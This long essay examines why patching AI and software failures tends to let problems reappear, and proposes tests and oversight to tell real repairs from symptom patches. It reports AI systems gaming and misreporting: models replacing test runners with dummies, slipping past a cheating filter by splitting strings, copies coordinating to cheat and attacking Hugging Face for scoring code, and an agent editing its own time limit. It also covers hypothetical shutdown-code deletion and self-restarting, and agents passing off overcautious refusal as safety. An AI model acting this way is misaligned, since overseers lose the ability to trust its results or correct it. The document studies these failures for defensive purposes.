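1. An AI chooses whichever option scores highest on a goal, such as human happiness.
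2. As it grows more capable, it considers options its developers did not foresee. Giving people heroin now scores highest.
3. The developers notice the plan and subtract a large penalty from any option they classify as giving people heroin.
4. The goal hasn't changed, so whatever made heroin score well still counts. Similar options probably share it, and some fall outside the penalty.
5. The AI chooses one of those, such as cocaine. The developers penalize that too, and the cycle repeats.

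In Arbital's story, the developers ban every drug plan they can think of, and the AI goes back to helping people take out the rubbish. Later it becomes too capable for the developers to edit, and it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates. The last patch seemed to work only because the AI had not yet found a better option.

The argument applies only to an AI that searches for ways to reach a goal, in a setting too complicated for developers to list all the similar options. In noughts and crosses, developers could ban the centre square and be sure that no other square was equivalent. The argument also assumes that developers cannot state exactly what they value. One commenter on the page accepted the reasoning but doubted its relevance, arguing that sensible people won't build a system that maximizes a simple goal minus a list of exceptions, because it looks so obviously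 doomed. The reply was that advanced systems would probably end up maximizing something anyway.

Training experiments offer some evidence for the fourth step. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models on coding tasks that rewarded them for passing tests, even if they cheated. This cheating is called reward hacking. Some of the tests could not be overwritten or special-cased, so the researchers expected them to require careful reasoning. GPT-OSS 120b instead replaced the program that ran the commands with a dummy that always reported success. Kimi K2.5 faced a filter that scanned its code for signs of cheating, and in one run got past it by joining the strings "import" and "lib".

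The researchers also added a prompt partway through training that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms. Cheating fell for a while and then rose again, because the tests still rewarded it. These results support the argument about optimizers, but the researchers had deliberately built tasks that could be exploited, so the results don't show how often a model would find a way round a well-designed block.

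### Learning a rule from many patches

Arbital's *Patch resistance* uses the term for problems that tend to reappear in another form after a simple fix. Suppose developers want an AI to have a shutdown button. The AI deletes the shutdown code, so they penalize that. It then writes a program to restart itself, and when they penalize that, it builds a separate system to carry on its work. Each plan serves the same purpose, since an AI can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running. Patch resistance can also arise because what people want is too complicated for a simple substitute to capture. For example, an AI told to produce smiles might force people's faces into position.

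A problem that resists patching may still be solvable. Early AI researchers struggled to represent that a burglar alarm suggests a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. They wrote increasingly elaborate rules for exceptions. Causal models made those rules unnecessary by representing both burglars and earthquakes as possible causes of the alarm. The successful repair was a better description of the problem, as with PHP's new rules for `range()`.

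The AI might also work out the general rule from the patches, a possibility Armstrong discusses in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids breaking white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. A better robot would infer from the growing list of patches that it shouldn't break vases. Armstrong asks whether patches such as "Don't vacuum the cat" could teach an AI something much further removed, such as not to imprison children, without simply teaching it to manipulate the person giving the patches.

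Commenters replied that neural networks often learn the simplest rule that fits their examples, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But the simplest rule is not always the intended one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may fit the examples just as well as "do what they want". The author later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

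### Aviation and the demons

In *AI Alignment is the Default*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that safety can accumulate from small fixes. He objects to a proposal called AI 2040, under which developers would pause at a high level of capability and use AI to research alignment. He compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. If an engine fails from metal fatigue, the authorities require engine inspections. Engineers also test aircraft before anything goes wrong and build in redundancy. Decker thinks AI developers can do the same, and that they cannot usefully work out fixes for systems that don't yet exist.

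Engine inspections are a better repair than Arbital's drug bans because they cover every engine that might have the same fault. But metal fatigue doesn't shift to parts that inspectors don't check, so the analogy is strongest for faults that don't adapt to the repair.

Scott Alexander makes this objection with a thought experiment on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Decker falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons put him to work and beat him for every mistake or escape attempt. He soon behaves perfectly. The demons then plan to make a million stronger copies of him, confident that beating will solve any new problem. His good behaviour so far is weak evidence of what the copies will do once punishment no longer works.

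Alexander's real example is from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing thousands of separate copies of its models on a benchmark of hacking skill. In June, some copies found a way to communicate. OpenAI noticed unusual traffic and shut it down without working out what was happening. In July, copies found a better channel, and about 1,200 of them shared a message board where they planned how to cheat on questions that were impossible to solve honestly. Hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the code that would score their answers.

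Alexander uses the incident to show that AI systems can coordinate in ways that aeroplanes don't. The incident also resembles the nearest unblocked strategy, since OpenAI had closed one channel without removing the reason to cheat. The models had already gone through ordinary alignment training. But Alexander concedes in a footnote that misbehaviour learned this way may not spread far beyond similar tasks, and that companies can remove impossible questions from their tests. Doing so would address a cause of the cheating, and is the kind of practical repair Decker has in mind.

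### When a model learns to cheat

In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested how far such misbehaviour spreads. They told models about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained them on tasks from Anthropic's production training where the cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned more broadly, acting against their developers' intentions in other settings. For example, they cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research.

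The researchers then gave these models ordinary safety training, which rewarded good answers to chat-like requests. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, where the model carried out tasks. A developer who looked only at the chat results would have thought the problem was solved.

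Three other remedies worked better: preventing the model from cheating during training, giving it safety training in more varied situations, and "inoculation prompting". Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but is less likely to learn that it is the sort of system that misbehaves. This reduced broader misalignment by 75–90%. Preventing the cheating is the more complete repair because it also removes the original behaviour, but developers first have to find the flaws in their tasks.

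Later experiments show that neither the spread nor the remedy is certain. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). Jose and Stastny used another open model and their own tasks (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026).

| Experiment | Models that learned to cheat | Broader misalignment | Effect of inoculation prompting |
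|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's models | Consistent | 75–90% reduction |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Inconsistent | No measurable benefit |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Clear increase | Prevented the increase |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b | Almost none | Not tested |

The differences could come from the models, the tasks or how the models first learned about the cheats. Yudelson and Ivanov's models found the cheats for themselves, and seem to have learned a collection of tricks without a broader change of character. Although such a model still cheats, the lack of a broader change is good news for anyone repairing it.

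Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model passed direct tests of this repair, endorsing the view when questioned and holding to it even in debate. But the repair made the outcome worse. After the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

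A repair can also leave misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful chat. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for the answer formatted as a Python string, which resembled the insecure examples, 22.3% were misaligned. A tester who didn't know about those examples would be unlikely to try that format.

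In another test, the model was trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Questions in the coding format still drew misaligned answers about ten times as often as standard questions, but only 0.41% of the time. So ordinary safety training removed most of the misbehaviour, even in the context where it was most likely to return.

An inoculation prompt can itself become a trigger for misaligned behaviour. After GPT-4.1 was trained with an inoculation prompt to give wrong answers to trivia questions, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned when the same prompt was present. The model showed no misalignment with two similarly worded prompts.

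### Agents that repair other models

If agents can repair a model's behaviour, they can try far more fixes than people can, but they can also optimize harder against the tests they are given. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and reward hacking. The models being repaired were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each proposed method, the agent could train the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agent then received scores on three to five benchmarks but never saw their questions.

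The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each benchmark:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of the gap on both gives a score of 40%, while closing 80% on one and none on the other gives zero, although the ordinary average is 40% in both cases.

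The gains held up fairly well on tests that the agents had not optimized against. On a hidden benchmark for each failure, the top-ranked method beat the untreated model in all ten cases. The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns. In these tests, the selected methods did better than the untreated models on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

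These results are good evidence that a repair can extend beyond the examples that prompted it. However, each hidden benchmark was designed to test the same mechanism in a different setting, so the results don't show that a repair extends to other mechanisms. Chen and colleagues treat lying under pressure and lying when told to as separate mechanisms, so a repair could pass by reducing the first without affecting the second.

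Generalization also depended on optimizing several benchmarks at once, as expected from the argument about optimizers. In one trial, the agents worked on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing, and received scores from only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed 2.0% of the gap on one unseen benchmark and made the model worse by 11.9% on another. Three teams that each optimized a single jailbreak benchmark similarly achieved almost no average improvement on unseen ones.

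The easiest way for an agent to make a model look safer was to make it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a larger experiment, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The researchers anticipated the problem and rejected any version that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original. The best accepted version scored 21.61, compared with 48.02 for the best rejected one. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections, so without that rule the agents would probably have presented an overcautious model as a safer one.

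Other losses were small enough to pass the capability check. In the main experiment, scores on a test of following detailed instructions fell for all ten repaired models, but the check would reliably detect only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points. A drop in all ten models is unlikely to be chance.

More optimization did not always bring more safety, either. On Petri's 10-point scale for deception, where lower is better, the untreated model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking lowered the score to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle method achieved nearly as much improvement as the winning method. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the benefits had stopped growing or only slowed.

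The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people made proposals. The comparison favoured the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly from agents that resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these was among the reported winners.

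In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best result closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, so this is weaker evidence of generalization than the results on the hidden benchmarks. The researchers didn't test whether any of the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

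People already knew how to measure all ten failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is harder to check, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. More benchmarks would not help with a failure that nobody has thought to measure.

### Retraining until the warning signs stop

Developers could instead audit each model for many kinds of misalignment and retrain it when they find signs of any. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes this for early AI systems with roughly human-level expertise. After finding a problem, developers look for the likely cause in the training data, rewards and records. They then return to a point in training before the problem arose, change the training and try again. They also keep monitoring the model after release.

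The proposal aims to treat the cause and avoid "simply masking the first symptoms". It also acknowledges that repeated retraining creates selection pressure to pass the audits. If many versions fail before one passes, that version may be well aligned, or it may only be better at passing.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all training attempts produce a good model, and that the audits pass every good model but miss 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 good models and 25 bad ones would pass, so about 5% of the passing models would be bad. If only 5% of attempts produced a good model, 50 good models and about 48 bad ones would pass, so nearly half of the passing models would be bad. A long series of failures suggests that good models are rare, so it should make developers less confident in an eventual pass.

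That calculation assumes the audits stay equally reliable. If developers keep changing the training in response to the same audits, they may also make bad models harder to detect. In the first example, if the audits missed 20% of bad models instead of 5%, the share of bad models among those that pass would rise from about 5% to 17%.

Anthropic relies on about half a dozen or more audits that work in different ways, such as examining a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. If six audits each missed half of all bad models, and their errors were independent, only about 1.6% of bad models would get past all six. They would miss many more if they shared a blind spot, such as a prompt format that none of them tried. Anthropic thinks developers with excellent, varied audits might repeat the process thousands of times, while those with only two or three audits could run into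 trouble after a handful of attempts.

Under the proposal, developers should change plans if retraining keeps failing in the same way. According to the proposal, the approach is also likely to become less reliable for systems much better than people at reasoning about AI safety, since such systems might find ways past the audits that no human tester had considered.

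## Tests and oversight that could tell resolution from patching

Combining different kinds of audit can catch a badly repaired model that a single audit would miss. The same approach suits agents that repair software, and is easier to apply because an evaluator can rerun a program as often as necessary. Researchers have tried most of the six tests below separately. Combining them is a proposal, as is counting how often a cause returns.

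### A test procedure

The evaluator starts with a bug whose cause the maintainers have identified. Before any agent sees the bug, the evaluator defines which failures belong to the same class. The agent receives the bug report and one input that triggers the failure. It submits a patch and a short diagnosis, or reports that the task is wrongly posed. The evaluator grades the patch and the diagnosis separately, then sets the next task on the code the agent changed.

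| Test | What it detects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden sibling failures | Patches that cover only the reported input | Tried |
| Checks of intended behaviour | Patches that stop the failure by breaking something else | Tried |
| Separately graded diagnosis | Agents that pass without understanding the failure | Tried, but grading by predictions is a proposal |
| Tasks with a wrong premise | Agents that act on a false report | Tried for bugs already fixed, proposed for reports that blame the wrong component |
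| Paired runs from two histories | Harm from the agent's own earlier code | Tried |
| Recurrence and cost per fix | Causes that return after an accepted repair | Proposed |

Running all six would be expensive. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that coding benchmarks should test the parts of an agent system separately. In response to a similar concern about cost, they say that adding even one measure improves on a single overall score. Hidden siblings and checks of intended behaviour are probably the best place to start, because researchers have already measured how many bad patches the two catch together.

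### Hidden sibling failures

A bug in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, shows why one crashing input is not enough to test a patch. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby should bundle them into a list. In one kind of assignment, a wrong number in the code prevented this, and mruby crashed when a later stage tried to read a plain value as a list. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's patch that checked for a list at the crash site. This stopped the reported crash, but several other routines read arguments in the same way, and a similar assignment still crashed one of them. If the first argument was itself a list, the patched program silently used it as if it were all the arguments.

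Shen and colleagues built a benchmark of 213 security bugs in C and C++ that tests for siblings like these. They found the siblings by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. One fuzzer followed the path of the original crash before branching off, and another explored more widely. In ten minutes per bug, the first found a median of 33 new crashing inputs and the second found a median of 4. An input counted as a sibling if it crashed the faulty program but not a version with a reference patch.

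This rule lets a program decide which failures belong to the class, but it relies on the reference patch being right. If the patch misses a sibling, the test misses it too. If the patch also fixes an unrelated crash, an agent can fail for not fixing a bug it was never told about. The researchers therefore examined every reference patch by hand, removed unrelated changes and discarded bugs whose official fix had missed the cause. That work is probably the main expense, since running 11 agents on all 213 tasks cost about $6,500, or less than $3 per attempt.

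Some siblings are sequences of actions. *SecProbe* (2026), which evaluates agents on security vulnerabilities, describes patches that handle each request correctly but fail across a series of requests. It also warns that an agent's own test may pass because a different check happened to reject the request. A sibling test should therefore confirm why the program refused an input.

### Checks of intended behaviour

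A patch can stop every related crash and still be a bad repair. In assimp, a library that reads 3D models, a loop skipped an invalid face without advancing its counter, causing the program to overrun its memory. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overrun but changed the number of faces the library returned.

Shen and colleagues detected such changes by comparing the outputs of the agent's version and the reference version on harmless inputs. They also ran each project's own tests. On average, agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but passed every check in only 45.3%. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash in 97.2% of tasks and passed every check in 59.2%. The benchmark includes only bugs whose fix lies outside the functions on the crash stack, so the gap is probably wider than for ordinary bugs. Newer models may do better.

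Comparing outputs caught faults that the other checks missed. Without it, the agents' scores would have been 8.1 points higher on average. Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only this comparison, and the researchers read them and concluded that none had fixed the bug.

The comparison can also reject good repairs that differ from the reference in harmless ways. Gorinova and colleagues recommend declaring which behaviours of a reference solution are required and which are incidental. An evaluator could then ignore the wording of an error message but not a change in the number of faces. Someone has to write these declarations for each task, and a mistake in them would affect every agent's score.

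Some faulty patches pass even the full set of checks. Shen and colleagues reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of those from Codex, and a similar share from Atlantis, a specialised repair system, left part of the cause in place.

These checks are harder to use outside a benchmark because an overseer has no reference version. The overseer can compare the patched program with the old one, but then a correct repair that deliberately changes behaviour will look like a fault.

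### What a passed sibling test is worth

Suppose that 60% of the fixes an overseer accepts are genuine. A genuine fix passes each sibling test with probability 0.95, since a test may be unreliable or too narrow, and a symptom patch passes with probability 0.3. If the results are independent, the probability that a fix is genuine after it passes n tests is:

0.6 × 0.95ⁿ ÷ (0.6 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.4 × 0.3ⁿ)

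The table applies this to 1,000 accepted fixes.

| Sibling tests, all passed | Genuine fixes remaining | Symptom patches remaining | Probability that a remaining fix is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| 1 | 570 | 120 | 83% |
| 2 | 542 | 36 | 94% |
| 3 | 514 | 11 | 98% |

Three tests remove nearly all the symptom patches, but 14% (1 − 0.95³) of genuine fixes fail at least one. About 18% of the rejected changes would therefore be genuine fixes.

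A more lenient rule would accept any fix that passes at least two of the three tests. This would keep more than 99% of genuine fixes, but 86 symptom patches would be accepted instead of 11, and the probability that an accepted fix was genuine would fall to 87%. When a fix fails only one test, having someone examine that failure may be better than applying either rule automatically.

### When the tests share a blind spot

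The jump from 83% to 98% depends on the tests being independent. Suppose instead that 80 of the 400 symptom patches pass every sibling test, because the tests all check for crashes and these patches turn crashes into wrong answers. If the other 320 pass each test with probability 0.125, then 120 symptom patches still pass a single test.

One pass still gives 83%, but three passes now give only 86%, and ten give 82%, slightly worse than one. The same 80 symptom patches pass no matter how many tests the evaluator adds, while each added test rejects a few more genuine fixes.

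A different kind of test helps much more. Suppose a check of the program's output passes 95% of the genuine fixes and 30% of the symptom patches that got through the three sibling tests. Adding this check would raise the probability that a passing change is a genuine fix from 86% to 95%.

The *PatchBench* results suggest that such blind spots are common. Codex stopped the original crash in about 207 tasks, and 126 of those patches (61%) passed every check. Of the 81 that failed a check, about 48 had survived all the sibling crashes, so surviving them raised the probability that a Codex patch would pass every check only from 61% to 72%. If each of the 81 failing patches had an independent 30% chance of passing each of several dozen siblings, almost none would have survived them all.

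### Humanity's First Exam

Close variants can also expose failures in tasks much simpler than software repair. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November, tested 18 models on 544 questions. Most people would find the questions easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

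The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

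Some of this drop came from repetition. Across all the models, about half of it came from questions that a model never answered correctly, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Variation between the questions in a family also mattered. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on just one of the four questions. An evaluator who picked one question at random from such a family would miss the weakness three times out of four.

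The results were close to what independence would predict. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times. If its results on the four questions in a family were independent, it would succeed on 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, of families. It actually succeeded on 80.5%.

That is encouraging for tests that use variants, but it may not apply to patches. A model answers each question separately, whereas a patch is fixed code, so a single guard can determine the result of many sibling tests. The choice of variant also matters. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, while the other three questions caused few errors.

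*Humanity's First Exam* does not test agents or repairs, but it supports the narrower point that success on one version of a task can hide failure on a close variant. Its failure rates are higher than they would be for typical easy questions because it includes only questions that at least one model failed during development.

### When sibling tests become a training target

If developers train models on sibling tests, passing them becomes weaker evidence of a genuine fix. Suppose training raises a symptom patch's chance of passing each test from 0.3 to 0.9 without making genuine fixes more common. Scores would be much higher, but even with independent tests, three passes would raise the probability of a genuine fix only from 60% to 64%.

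Training on sibling tests could also improve repairs. If the tests cover enough different failures, correcting the cause may be the easiest way to pass them all. The agents that repaired other models' behaviour got much better results on unseen tests when they optimised for several benchmarks instead of one. However, Le and colleagues warn that wrongly failing good work also does damage, because it discourages good behaviour. In the earlier example, training on three sibling tests would penalise 14% of genuine fixes.

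A similar problem can arise within a single repair. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system that searches for new attacks on a patch and uses them to correct it. This should produce stronger patches, but the evaluator then needs to grade the final patch with attacks the system hasn't used. The extra rounds also cost more than a single attempt.

Evaluators can protect their tests in several ways. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private. Shen and colleagues moved old bugs into newer versions of each project and rewrote the surrounding code so that the original fix no longer applied. About a quarter of agents' patches were very similar to the developers' patches on an older benchmark of public bugs, but almost none were on the altered bugs. Some patches may have been similar because the bug had one obvious fix, but the drop suggests that memory played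 a part.

A second set of siblings, made by a different method and used only occasionally, would also help. If scores rise on the regular set but not on the second, agents are probably learning the tests. Using the second set to choose between models would gradually make it unreliable too.

### Grading the diagnosis

Hidden siblings show whether a patch works but not whether the agent has identified why. *EviRepair* (2026) includes a form on which a reviewer records whether the patch addresses the named root cause, then separately grades criteria such as whether it blocks the attack, preserves compatibility and has enough evidence behind it. A patch that fails an essential item cannot pass overall unless the reviewer accepts a stated reason for waiving that item.

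The form is weak when the named cause is wrong, because a patch could fully address that cause and still miss the real one. Investigators may also disagree about which of several causes to name.

Evaluators could get round this by grading the agent's predictions. Before editing the code, the agent would list other inputs that should fail for the same reason and similar inputs that should work. The evaluator could then run them on the faulty program. For mruby, an agent with a good diagnosis would predict a crash in other routines that read arguments, but an agent that thought the fault lay in the routine that crashed probably would not.

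This takes little extra computation, but an agent could make safe predictions by changing an irrelevant detail of the original input. The evaluator should therefore give more credit for predictions about inputs that reach a different part of the program. Asking for a diagnosis may also make the agent more careful than usual, so the evaluator should omit the request from some runs.

### Tasks with a wrong premise

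An agent also needs to recognise when the bug report is wrong. FixedBench showed that agents often edit working code when given reports of bugs that are already fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research finding that duplicates can make up to 49% of bug reports, so unnecessary requests are a normal part of maintenance.

A benchmark of false bug reports also needs true ones, or an agent could get a perfect score by refusing every task. The evaluator could pair two versions of each task, one in which the bug report is true and one in which it is false, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that always or never edited the code would then score zero.

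Tasks in which the bug has already been fixed are easy to make from existing benchmarks. Reports that blame the wrong component are more realistic tests of misframing, but someone has to build them by hand. For example, an evaluator could use the library's missing reminders, giving the agent the complaints, a clean delivery log and both address tables, then asking it to repair the mail server. To pass, the agent would have to report that the reminders were going to old addresses, or correct the address source if the instructions allowed it.

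Such a task can mislead if the evidence against the report is unavailable or too obvious. Before using the task, the evaluator should check that people with the same access can find the mistake. The score should also depend on the evidence the agent gives, since an agent might guess that a strange task is a trick.

### Following repairs over a sequence

SWE-Maintain runs an agent on the same task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code left by the agent's earlier work, to show whether that work is making the next task harder. *ChainSWE* (2026) adds a third run, in which the agent works from its own code and also keeps its conversation from earlier bugs. Comparing the two runs on the agent's own code shows whether remembering the earlier work helps the agent or leads it to repeat its mistakes.

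Using two histories roughly doubles the compute needed, and the extra run triples it. The comparison can also mislead if a later change in the project deliberately broke an earlier test, so Pan and colleagues stopped using such tests.

Neither design counts returning causes. To do that, the evaluator could plant several causes in a program, each with its own siblings, and report failures one at a time as users might. After accepting a repair, the evaluator would run the hidden siblings. If any still failed, one of them would arrive later as a new bug report, with nothing to connect it to the earlier one. This would provide the repeated complaints that were missing from the experiments on inherited code. It would give two measures:

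- Recurrence rate = accepted repairs followed by another failure from the same cause ÷ all accepted repairs
- Cost per lasting fix = cost of all repair attempts ÷ number of causes that stopped returning

For example, an agent that spends $3 on each repair but needs three repairs to remove a cause costs $9 per lasting fix. An agent that removes the cause with one $6 repair is cheaper, although its first repair costs twice as much.

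The recurrence rate would be misleading if the sequence ended before a sibling appeared, or if the agent removed the feature that the sibling used. Planted bugs may also be easier to trace than natural ones, which often have several causes.

Faults in the test setup can distort measurements of how long a fix takes. In Le and colleagues' experiments, Claude Code tried to consult a second model before every command, but their system could not reach that model, so each command was delayed by about two minutes. The agent's own record did not show why. Measuring time per fix would have made the agent look extremely slow, especially on large projects that needed many commands.

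### Watching agents in use

Outside a benchmark, nobody knows the true causes in advance, so an overseer has to look for signs that a problem is returning. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. It argues that to oversee an agent effectively, people must know what it can do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over it and intervene in time. A pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell when to press it. The paper recommends building in points of friction where people can inspect and redirect an agent's work before a small mistake grows.

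A shared incident record could create such points. Each entry would include the visible failure, the suspected cause, the evidence for that cause and the repair. For each new incident, the agent would search for earlier ones with the same suspected cause and link them. This proposal depends on the suspected causes being right. In the library example, an agent convinced that the mail server was at fault would put that in every entry. The record should therefore also link incidents by who was affected and what went wrong for them, since these facts don't depend on the diagnosis.

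Overseers can also count how often agents edit the same component to repair it. This is easy to do from the change history, but the signal is weak. In one of the studies of merged code, only about one in five pull requests whose files were later fixed had a confirmed follow-up repair. A high count is a reason to look at a component, but it doesn't prove that earlier repairs failed. Components that change often will also have higher counts, so the overseer should compare each component with its own past rate.

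Gorinova and colleagues describe reverts and incident reports as close to the truth but slow and hard to attribute to a particular change. They suggest using these signals to decide which faster signals to trust. An overseer could check every few months whether the components with the most repeat edits were also the ones where incidents kept recurring, and stop using the repeat-edit count if they weren't.

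### A limit on repeated repairs

Once an agent has made a set number of repairs for the same suspected cause, it should have to stop editing and re-examine the original complaint. It would separate observations from assumptions and look for evidence against its current explanation. In the library example, it might trace a single reminder from the program to the member who complained, which would show that the message had arrived at an address the member no longer read.

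The right limit depends on how often good repairs are mistaken for failed ones. Suppose that after 10% of good repairs, an unrelated failure appears within a month and looks like a recurrence. A limit of one return would interrupt one good repair in ten. A limit of two returns in a row would interrupt about one in a hundred if the coincidences were independent, but it would let a misframed repair continue for longer. A lower limit makes sense when each failure does serious harm.

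The agent must be able to finish by reporting that the task is wrongly posed, and the operator should count a well-supported report as completed work. Otherwise, the agent may have to choose between adding another patch and appearing to fail. But the permission that made agents less likely to edit working code also made them more likely to leave bad patches in place, so someone should check a sample of these reports.

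The agent should not control the limit. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An agent that could edit the incident record might similarly reset the count or relabel a returning failure.

Whoever receives an escalation also needs the time, expertise and authority to act on it. Passi and Singh warn that people without these can be blamed for failures they had no practical way to prevent. If a maintainer has 50 escalations to approve in one morning, the limit will probably do little good.

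### Expiry dates for stopgaps

A stopgap can become permanent because nobody returns to it. To prevent this, an agent could label the change as temporary and record the failure it stops, what remains unfixed, who is responsible and when the stopgap expires. The record should be in the same system that tracks other work, since a comment in the code is easy to overlook.

On the expiry date, the system should reopen the ticket and notify the person responsible, who could replace the stopgap, extend it with a stated reason or make it permanent. The system should not remove the stopgap automatically, because the failure could return at a bad moment. If the agent could approve extensions itself, it could keep postponing this review.

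A stopgap's review date should reflect how much harm the stopgap might hide. A cap on a loop that can give wrong results may need review within days, while a workaround for a cosmetic fault could last until the next major release. Someone should also monitor how many stopgaps are open and how often people extend them. A growing total could be an early sign of the capability trap, though it might only mean that agents are more honest about which repairs are temporary.

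### The objection that early scores punish deeper repair

An agent that removes causes may clear fewer failures at first, as in the worse-before-better path of the feedback models. The agent that patched symptoms would then score higher in a short evaluation. This is a good reason to measure performance over a sequence and report the whole path as well as the average. Fixing the length of the sequence in advance also prevents anyone from stopping the test when their preferred agent is ahead.

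But a poor start doesn't show that an agent is doing valuable work. In *Everything but the Software*, Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026) had agents build the same small Python package through ten features, then make a change they hadn't known was coming. When agents tidied the code after each feature, it became cleaner, but the package passed only 1.19 percentage points more of the hidden tests than when agents had longer sessions for building features. Where complete billing was available, tidying cost 1.84 to 2.25 times as much as building the features alone.

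With a Gemini model, 8 of the 21 runs with tidying completed the later change, compared with 16 of 21 when agents reviewed the code after each feature without editing it. The experiment covers only one package, and its control runs were within about three points of a perfect score before the final change, so tidying had little room to improve the results. It also tested general tidying, not the removal of known causes. Still, the result is a reason not to reward an agent merely for doing slower or more ambitious work.

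An evaluator can ask an agent that wants extra time for a deeper repair to forecast which failures will stop and by when. If they did not stop, the extra time would count against the agent. This would give useful work time to show results without excusing every bad early score, although agents would need some allowance for honest uncertainty.

### The objection that some problems deserve only a patch

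Removing a cause is sometimes a waste of effort. Suppose a patch takes one hour, the failure will return four times before the program is retired, and each return takes up two hours. Patching is then better than removing the cause if it takes nine hours in total and removal would take 40.

A benchmark can tell the agent whether the user wants a lasting repair or quick relief. It should also score a patch that the agent calls a stopgap separately from one it presents as a full repair, even if the code is the same.

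The nine-hour estimate holds only if someone notices each time the failure returns. If the patch hides the failure, the user may think it is harmless while it corrupts data or produces wrong results. A patch is also hard to justify by counting hours if a single recurrence could seriously injure someone. But an agent also makes a mistake if it insists on finding the deepest cause of an ordinary nuisance in a program that will soon be gone.
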